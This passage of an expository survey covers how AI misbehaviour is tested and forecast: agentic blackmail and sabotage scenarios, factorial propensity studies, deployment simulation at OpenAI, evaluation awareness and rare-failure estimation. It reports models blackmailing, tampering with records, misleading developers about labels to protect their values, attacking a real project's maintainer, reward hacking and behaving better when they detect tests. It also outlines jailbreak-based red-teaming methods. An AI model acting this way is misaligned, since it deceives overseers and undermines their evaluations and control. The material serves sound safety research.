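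Anthropic's later investigation supports the story explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. They think Claude took the test prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the text it first learned from, including science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so a change of character was again only part of the explanation.

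If they are right, the blackmail had much in common with failures under natural shift, because safety training had covered chat and the model was now working as an agent. The researchers found this gap by searching for an extreme situation, but ordinary work could also expose it.

Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing Millière's diagnosis when they tried to fix the problem. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down similar opportunities to misbehave. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

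Another dataset contained no scenarios of this kind, only conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

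These results support Millière's claim that rewarding good behaviour can produce shallow dispositions. They are also some evidence against the idea that current training methods can't do better, because the effects of training on reasons carried over to unfamiliar situations. But the model may simply have learned a broader pattern, so the results don't show that it now deliberates as a person does.

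The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail evaluation. The zeros are less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate also rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal signals that it was in a test.

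New searches have found other failures. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for simulated jobs in which recent models would misbehave, then ran each model 20 times in the scenarios they found. In one, an AI company plans an experiment that the agent has already objected to. In another, a founder closing a company wants to hide a payment to himself. In a third, a company appears to have misreported a safety result.

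| Misbehaviour counted | Highest rate | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Secretly sabotaging the experiment** | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Tampering with company records** | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| **Leaking confidential information outside the company** | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They refined the scenarios against particular models, so another model's low rate may mean only that they didn't find the scenarios in which it fails. The samples are also small. Seeing no failures in 20 independent runs rules out only failure rates above about 14%, and only for that scenario.

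Their fourth failure provides cleaner evidence. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label its behaviour as compliant or non-compliant with those instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that the developer would train future models against behaviour labelled "non-compliant", but only 3.3% of the time when told that the developer would train against behaviour labelled "compliant".

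The transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important, so the 74.4% rate isn't a general error rate. But both versions used the same transcripts, so their selection can't easily explain the difference. The stated consequence changed the label. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases when it had an explicit option to decline.

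In some of the written reasoning, the models objected that an accurate label would teach future models to stop refusing harmful requests. Unlike in the jailbreak argument, the models here seem to have had a moral commitment and been willing to mislead their developer to protect it. A searched-for failure can therefore show either that a value is missing or that it is too strong relative to honesty.

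### Changing one factor at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure what drives such behaviour without relying on a few striking scenarios. It considers two explanations for why a model resists shutdown. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that exploits its weak resistance to manipulation, in which case a different prompt could have produced almost any other behaviour. The overall rate of resistance can't show which explanation is right, but it helps to vary the threat to the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

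This comparison can mislead if researchers found the scenario by searching for failures. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in every scenario. A tester who writes 50 scenarios involving a threat and runs each one 20 times has about a 95% chance of finding at least one with two or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 10%. If the tester removes the threat from that scenario and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back toward 2%. The threat would then appear to have caused the misbehaviour, although it had no effect.

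Chance can't explain a rate like 96% in 100 runs. But Anthropic had refined its blackmail prompts, with the threat included, on two Claude models, so other changes to the wording might also have lowered those models' rates. Results from the other models are better evidence, because Anthropic hadn't fitted the prompts to them.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI also had to search, because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. To limit the bias from searching, they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and on random combinations of the factors they wanted to study. They ended up with 11 environments and more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. They call the behaviour they measured "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because it often had innocent explanations.

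They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaving would serve a goal, such as a threat to the model or a conflict between its goals and those of the people it worked for. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. They then fitted this model:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

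Here *b* is the baseline for a given model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising a contribution by ln 2, or about 0.69, doubles the odds, which would take a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to about 50%. This lets researchers compare a factor's effect in environments where misbehaviour is rare with its effect where it is common.

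Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors could explain, and their share didn't clearly rise or fall with model capability. Giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict had some of the largest effects. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. This consistency is hard to explain if each result was a quirk of one prompt. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, which is some evidence against a strong, general drive for self-preservation.

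Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had only a small effect on how often the models misbehaved, which also fits the story explanation. An agent carefully pursuing an outcome should misbehave much less when doing so would achieve nothing, whereas a model responding to the drama of the situation might not. But the models may have missed the clues about whether an action would work, since these were subtler than the goal conflicts and threats, which the prompts often discussed over several paragraphs.

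Even a consistent effect doesn't always reflect a bad motive. In one environment, a user asked the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour because time was short, but it may have been ordinary caution.

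Järviniemi and colleagues' method gives better evidence about the causes of misbehaviour, but this still isn't evidence about ordinary use, because they optimized the environments to produce misbehaviour. They say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

### AISI's replays

In simulated environments, a model may misbehave because it thinks no real people are involved. A test that AISI ran in July 2026 makes this explanation harder to accept. Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyberattack safeguards off, sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

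AISI then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In some replays, AISI told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was part of an exercise, the correction should have helped. The model may not have believed the correction, but the result still resembles the pattern in the jailbreak argument, in which a model can state a rule and fail to follow it. The attack rate in the replays doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in everyday use, because AISI chose the scenario after it had gone wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also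 said more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

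## Which kind of test predicts behaviour in use

Before releasing a model, a developer can forecast how often it will misbehave for ordinary users, and later check the forecast against real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI and compared their forecasts with predictions based on prompts that had made earlier models fail.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, replays real ChatGPT conversations with the unreleased model. Another model, GPT-5, grades each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 grades real replies using the same instructions. If it tends to miss a kind of failure, it should miss it both times, so the comparison can be fair even if neither rate is accurate.

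The sample came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the company's coding product, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 come close to real predictions. Williams and colleagues registered a first set in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

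According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was this high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster who knew only that models invent facts more often than they encourage self-harm would achieve some correlation too.

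The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some poor ones:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Helping with violent crime** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Encouraging emotional reliance** | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
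| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

### Prompts that made earlier models fail

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests are the natural comparison because they also use real prompts, but ones selected for difficulty. OpenAI warns that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". The tests could still help with forecasting if models that do worse on them also do worse in use.

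The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 possible changes in the rate in real use. In 13 of these cases, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

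This comparison rests on only 13 cases. The two methods differed in five of them, three of which concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test showed no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as a wrong prediction. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

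The extremism result does show, however, that a fixed set of hard prompts stops being informative once models pass all of them, even if the failure still happens in use. Williams and colleagues had the same problem when they converted scores on the prompts into real rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so they estimated 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0.

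Image classification offers a precedent. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined ImageNet-A, a test set containing only photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, had got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets that weren't filtered this way, later classifiers closed the gap with their accuracy on ordinary photographs much more slowly.

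Some of the difficulty of ImageNet-A was therefore specific to ResNet-50 and similar classifiers. Prompts selected because an older chatbot failed on them may likewise exaggerate how much its successors have improved, and may miss failures that only the successors have.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, still reports results on challenging requests from real traffic and on attacks by human red teamers. Testing on these is reasonable if the aim is to find out how a model handles hard cases, particularly rare and severe ones that a random sample would probably miss.

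### Where simulation fell short

A forecaster could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better overall than this assumption. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. If the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66).

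A few kinds of misbehaviour largely determined that result. Simulation gained a lot by predicting the rise in lying about tools, but lost about as much on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the cases that changed most disadvantages the no-change forecast.

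The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the replay set-up. They found that the set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

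That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. But agents make the set-up harder to get right. An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and the results of hundreds of earlier tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

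A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the model simulating the tools could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions. This result matters more, since a convincing simulation could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

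Simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation. The older model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies, so the method could miss a new model's tendency to build on its own mistakes. Simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments, but these may have included few of the very long conversations in which such mistakes accumulate.

Even a perfect simulation could mispredict failure rates in use, because those rates change over time. Rates for a single model varied from week to week, and the median variation during one model's release was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the model's standing instructions after release. A failure rate in use therefore depends partly on the period in which it is measured, and forecasts may improve if developers replay only the most recent conversations.

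Rare failures are the most serious limitation. Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur as often as about once in 35,000 replies. They found none. With 700,000 conversations, the 3/n bound would rule out anything more common than about 1 in 230,000, but they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common failure, before GPT-5.1's release.

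OpenAI says its simulations can detect failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Studying rarer failures requires a sample that deliberately over-represents conversations where failures are likely, with a correction for that weighting.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection of chats that Seegmiller and Preum used to study shifts in prompts. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people used AI differently. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, they were right 63.9% of the time.

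In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are precise enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but often not precise enough to tell whether a new model is an improvement.

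Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although the conversations were older than the model. Old conversations can therefore reveal new failures, provided the requests in them are enough to trigger those failures. Forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat is also a poor guide to very long conversations, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

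Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

Developers can also let outside researchers examine their tests. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

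### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

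| | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector labels the transcript a test** | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| **The model says it is in an alignment test** | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| **The model reasons about oversight** | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The last two rows cover only the alignment tests. The first also includes tests of ability, such as competition mathematics.

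The detector's near-perfect score shows that the tests are recognizable, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested each time. The detector relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations were mostly understandable, since some of those users were trying out the model's abilities and others wanted help with school assignments. The rates of metagaming are more worrying, because the model often considered its overseers without being asked. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones on all three measures, and the detector labelled only 5.1% of them as tests.

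Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced alignment tests of current models. For example, according to a comment under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, safety training reduced reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 partly because the model learned to behave better when it recognized an alignment test, and o3 still reward hacks in real use. Ivanov writes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the testing organization Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

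The bias can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and 0.1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11% of them. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations, nearly nine times as often. A later model that differed only in classifying tests more accurately would seem safer in testing, but would behave the same in real use.

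This affects tests with innocent contexts as well as searches for failures. A researcher who writes a long conversation with a distressed user may see no harmful replies because the model detected that the user was artificial. The 3/n bound would then apply to the failure rate in conversations that look like tests, rather than the rate in real use.

If a model recognises an adversarial search as a test, the results can understate or overstate its tendency to misbehave. It may behave well and hide a real weakness, or it may misbehave because it assumes no real person will be harmed. The search makes this bias worse because it keeps the scenarios that produce the most misbehaviour. Those could be the ones the model found most convincing or the ones it took least seriously, and we can't tell which from the failure rate alone.

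Replaying real conversations avoids most, but not all, of these problems. According to a reply under the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper, models in both real use and simulations tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Unusual but innocent situations may therefore seem like tests to a model. If so, the model might be unusually careful in some of them and unusually careless in others, and a tester would need to observe real use to find out which.

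### Do the two kinds of failure share a cause?

If attacks and unusual contexts exposed the same weakness, testing a model against one would help predict how it handles the other. Researchers studied this in image classifiers before chatbots were common and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 classifiers trained to recognize objects in photographs. They wanted to know whether resisting artificial changes, such as adversarial examples, went along with coping well with new photographs that nobody had altered. A simple comparison would mislead, because more accurate classifiers tend to do better on everything. So they defined a classifier's effective robustness as

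ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new photographs expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. A classifier has positive effective robustness only if acc₂ is higher than β(acc₁).

With this adjustment, robustness to adversarial examples did not predict robustness to a newly collected set of photographs (a correlation of −0.05), and robustness to artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions predicted it only weakly (0.24). Training on much larger and more varied collections of photographs was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

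An exception was video, where classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples gave more consistent answers across neighbouring frames than expected, by 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ slightly, much as an adversarial example does from the original picture. But the training had made these classifiers less accurate overall, so an ordinary classifier still did better on the first set.

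Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted pictures are the same phenomenon. A small colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Random noise moves the picture in a random direction. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

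d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. So if random changes of size 5.54 cause an error only 1% of the time, a well-chosen change less than a twentieth as large will cause one every time.

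The boundaries in real networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. Adversarial examples therefore follow from an ordinary error rate, the large number of directions in which a picture can change, and an attacker who can choose the best direction, and they don't require any strange defect. Training against attacks also reduced errors on noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures gave some protection against attacks.

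The two studies are compatible because Ford and colleagues compared attacks with random changes to the same picture, while Taori and colleagues mostly compared them with different pictures. Even some artificial corruptions didn't fit the pattern in Ford and colleagues' experiments. For example, training against attacks cut accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%.

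Language models could show a similar split. A jailbreak found by slightly rewording a request might predict fairly well how the model responds to other wordings of that request, but be little help in predicting how it behaves in Hausa or in the third week of a user's conversation about pi. This is only an analogy, since text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel.

One proposed common cause in language models is the character the model plays. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, link jailbreaks to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on answers written in the voice of an evil, flattering or fact-inventing assistant. The answers were to everyday questions about health, careers and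 car maintenance, but the models showed these traits in other subjects, and the evil version kept almost all of its general knowledge.

Su and colleagues then tried jailbreaks written to suit each character. These succeeded 45% to 81% of the time against the fine-tuned models, but at most 1% against the original models. The researchers also measured activity along a direction inside the model associated with evil behaviour. This activity was high when a jailbreak worked on the evil model and close to normal when the model refused a direct request.

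This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work by activating a hidden evil character. The attacks barely affected models that hadn't first learned one. The measurements are also correlational, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. They averaged activity over the model's own response, so a harmful answer might produce more "evil" activity than a refusal simply because of its content. The study also didn't test unusual but innocent contexts. The better evidence of a common cause is still Lu and colleagues' finding that holding a model near its assistant persona reduced harm from both jailbreaks and innocent drift.

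### Two tests, almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll made a comparison closer to Taori and colleagues', but for language models, and got a very different result. They ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that target serious misbehaviour such as deception and undermining oversight.

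Eleven models appeared in both tests. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. They differed only in the order of three models. This is surprising because one test used ordinary and often trivial messages (3% of the conversations were only a greeting), while the other was designed to elicit bad behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, inexpensive tests on public data could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, complying too readily or misjudging when to refuse. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would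 be weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

They also warn that an OpenAI model may rate other OpenAI models too highly. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

The agreement is compatible with the poor predictions from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were used to predict changes in one kind of misbehaviour between successive models from the same company. Ranking models from several companies by their overall behaviour is easier, because the models differ more and errors on particular behaviours can cancel out.

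Taori and colleagues' adjustment also suggests a reason to favour the second explanation. Before they adjusted for general accuracy, more accurate classifiers did better on nearly every test, even without any special robustness. Newer language models likewise tend to do better on both WildChat and Petri, so the two tests could rank models almost identically even if neither predicted the other among models of similar quality. Sheahan and Carroll didn't adjust for this, and eleven models are too few to do it well. A more informative study would compare models of the same generation and score Petri's most serious failures separately from the common ones.

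## Estimating how often a searched-for failure would occur

Searching for failures doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use, and random sampling, including OpenAI's replays of real conversations, misses the rarest ones. Researchers have recently adapted three statistical methods to estimate how often language models would fail in these rare ways. Importance sampling searches for failures, then corrects for how strongly the search favoured them. Extrapolation measures how close the model comes to failing in the contexts a tester has, and uses this to predict how it would behave in rarer ones. Splitting treats a severe failure as the last in a series of increasingly serious stages, and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before.

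### Rare contexts and rare responses

A failure's overall rate depends on how often each context occurs and how often the model fails in it:

rate = Σ p(x) · r(x)

p(x) is the probability of context *x* under the reference distribution, r(x) is the elicitation probability of *x*, and the sum covers all contexts. A failure can be rare because few contexts cause it, because the model seldom gives the bad response even in those contexts, or both. A tester looks for rare contexts by trying more contexts, and for rare responses by sampling more responses to each context.

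Drawing one response per context can miss failures that show up only across many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

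Some of that increase may come from the automated judge, since false alarms accumulate over repeated sampling.

The elicitation probability of one request is also a poor guide to that of similar requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to make it more effective, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Even a very precise estimate for one request therefore doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use.

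### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses two distributions. The reference distribution *p* gives the probability of each context in the kind of use the tester cares about. The search distribution *q* gives the probability that the search produces that context. The tester draws *n* contexts from *q*, runs the model once on each, and computes

estimate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the model failed on context xᵢ and 0 if it didn't. If the search produces a context a thousand times as often as ordinary use does, its weight p/q is one thousandth, which cancels the search's preference for it. On average, the estimate equals the true rate, provided the search has some chance of producing every context that occurs in use and can cause the failure.

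Suppose one in a million conversations under *p* is of a certain kind. A search that produces only this kind, in the same relative proportions as *p*, oversamples each of these conversations a million-fold, so each one has a weight of one millionth. If 400 of 1,000 samples fail, the estimated failure rate is 40% of one millionth, or about 400 failures per billion conversations. A tester who sampled directly from *p* would need about a billion conversations to see as many failures.

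Much of the recent work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center. They studied networks with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. A "failure" meant that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

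Wu and Hilton tested two versions of importance sampling. One used gradients to estimate which input tokens made the target more likely, then sampled those tokens more often. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, guided by an adapted jailbreak attack. Both were more accurate than two methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores. The random walk did better on the larger networks, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

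"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" concludes that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate probabilities, as long as the tester can compute p/q, where p is an input's probability under the original distribution and q is its probability under the red-teaming method. This was possible in the paper's experiment because the tokens were independent, so an input's probability was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

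In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built their inputs from templates so that they would know how likely each input was. Each template was a school maths problem with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 equally likely versions. Their search began with every value equally likely, then repeatedly shifted toward values that appeared in failures. This works because failures cluster around particular values. On a problem about juggling, for example, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

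To separate rare problems that the model usually gets wrong from chance errors, Kim and colleagues had the model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong. For one model and template, taking 16 answers instead of 4 increased the method's advantage over uniform sampling from about 4-fold to 16-fold, because the remaining failures depended more on the problem and less on chance. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. In another comparison, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. These failures were all arithmetic mistakes on problems generated from templates, and no similar template exists for everything a distressed user might write.

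Weights are much easier to compute when the context is fixed and only the response varies, because a language model calculates the probability of every token it writes. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it ran. They sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, this matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

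In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the unsafe version by changing the model's weights and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used two small models and events whose true probabilities they could check, such as whether a response contained particular tokens. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates on the smaller model, GPT-2, were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a one in 10 million risk from a one in 10 billion risk.

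### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, aim to predict failures that never appear in testing. A single response either fails or doesn't, but the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to a given context fails, can take any value between 0 and 1. A context that causes a failure once in 2,000 responses is therefore a warning, even if the model's first response to it is safe.

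They measure the elicitation probability *r* of each test context and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log r)

The score rises with *r* and spreads out the very small probabilities, which would otherwise all be close to zero. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of contexts above a given score follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of contexts that score above ψ, and *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. They then extend it to find the score that one context in *n* would exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

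Here is an invented example with 1,000 test contexts, in which the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of contexts grows tenfold:

| Number of contexts | Score that one of them would exceed | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| **100 (measured)** | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| **1,000 (measured)** | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| **10,000 (forecast)** | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| **100,000 (forecast)** | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| **1,000,000 (forecast)** | −0.5 | 19% |

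A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 contexts would probably see no failures. But the line predicts that a million contexts would include one where the model fails nearly a fifth of the time.

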